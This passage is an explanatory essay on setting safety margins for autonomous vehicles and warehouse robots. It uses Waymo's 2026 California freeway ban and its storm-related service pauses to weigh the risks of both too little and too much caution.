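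More cars entered closed lanes after the update. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The department cited three cars that had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. It will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo responded that the Highway 101 events involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

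Waymo widened its margin within a day of the May events. The later failures suggest that it narrowed the margin too early, or that its tests did not cover enough kinds of work zone. The public record is not enough to tell which, because it does not show how many closed zones the cars passed correctly before each return to the freeway.

The number of zones tested would matter. Suppose test cars had passed 1,000 closed zones without entering one. The upper limit on the failure rate would be three in 1,000, so a fleet that passes 100 closed zones a day could still enter one about every three days. The test zones would also need to include different layouts of cones, signs and lighting, because 1,000 passes of the same few zones would be much weaker evidence.

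### The cost of too much caution

Widening a safety margin can also create danger. If a longer protective field makes the warehouse fleet stop abruptly 200 more times a day, and one in 10,000 of those stops leads to a forklift hitting the robot from behind, the change causes a collision about every 50 days. The original fault would have injured someone about every 63 days. A forklift bumping a robot is usually less serious than a robot hitting a person, but the operator has to count both. Many of the abrupt stops could be avoided if the robots slowed down before reaching the shelf end.

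A stopped car can also block the road. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) also reports the suspension. Refusing to drive into deep water is safer than losing control in it, but a line of stranded cars could delay an ambulance. It is better to keep the cars away from streets likely to flood, which requires a decision before the storm.

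Waymo did this the following week. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company planned to pause rides from 23 November because of forecast storms. An early pause prevents stranded cars, but passengers lose the service even if the worst rain never comes. The freeway problem also affected people far from the work zones in California. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway driving across the United States, where five of its 13 operating areas had offered it.

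Restricting a robot's use can also reduce safety if people switch to something more dangerous. Suppose human drivers injure someone once every million miles and robotaxis do so half as often. If a pause moves two million miles of trips to human drivers, it leads to one extra injury. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that preventing harm by human drivers is a main reason for deploying self-driving cars quickly.

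This argument is weaker when the restriction covers only the conditions in which the robot performs badly. A robotaxi that is safer than people on average may still be worse than they are at recognising a closed freeway lane, and it can still make ordinary city trips if the operator keeps it off freeways. But avoiding freeways may mean longer routes past more pedestrians, so the operator has to compare the risks of whole trips.

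A narrow restriction disrupts less work, so it is easier to keep until there is enough evidence to reconsider it. A speed limit only at blind shelf ends, for example, delays fewer deliveries than one throughout the warehouse. The operator can also decide, on the day the limit starts, which measurements would justify removing it. Without those criteria, the operator may drop a useful limit when deliveries fall behind, or keep a needless one for years because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.
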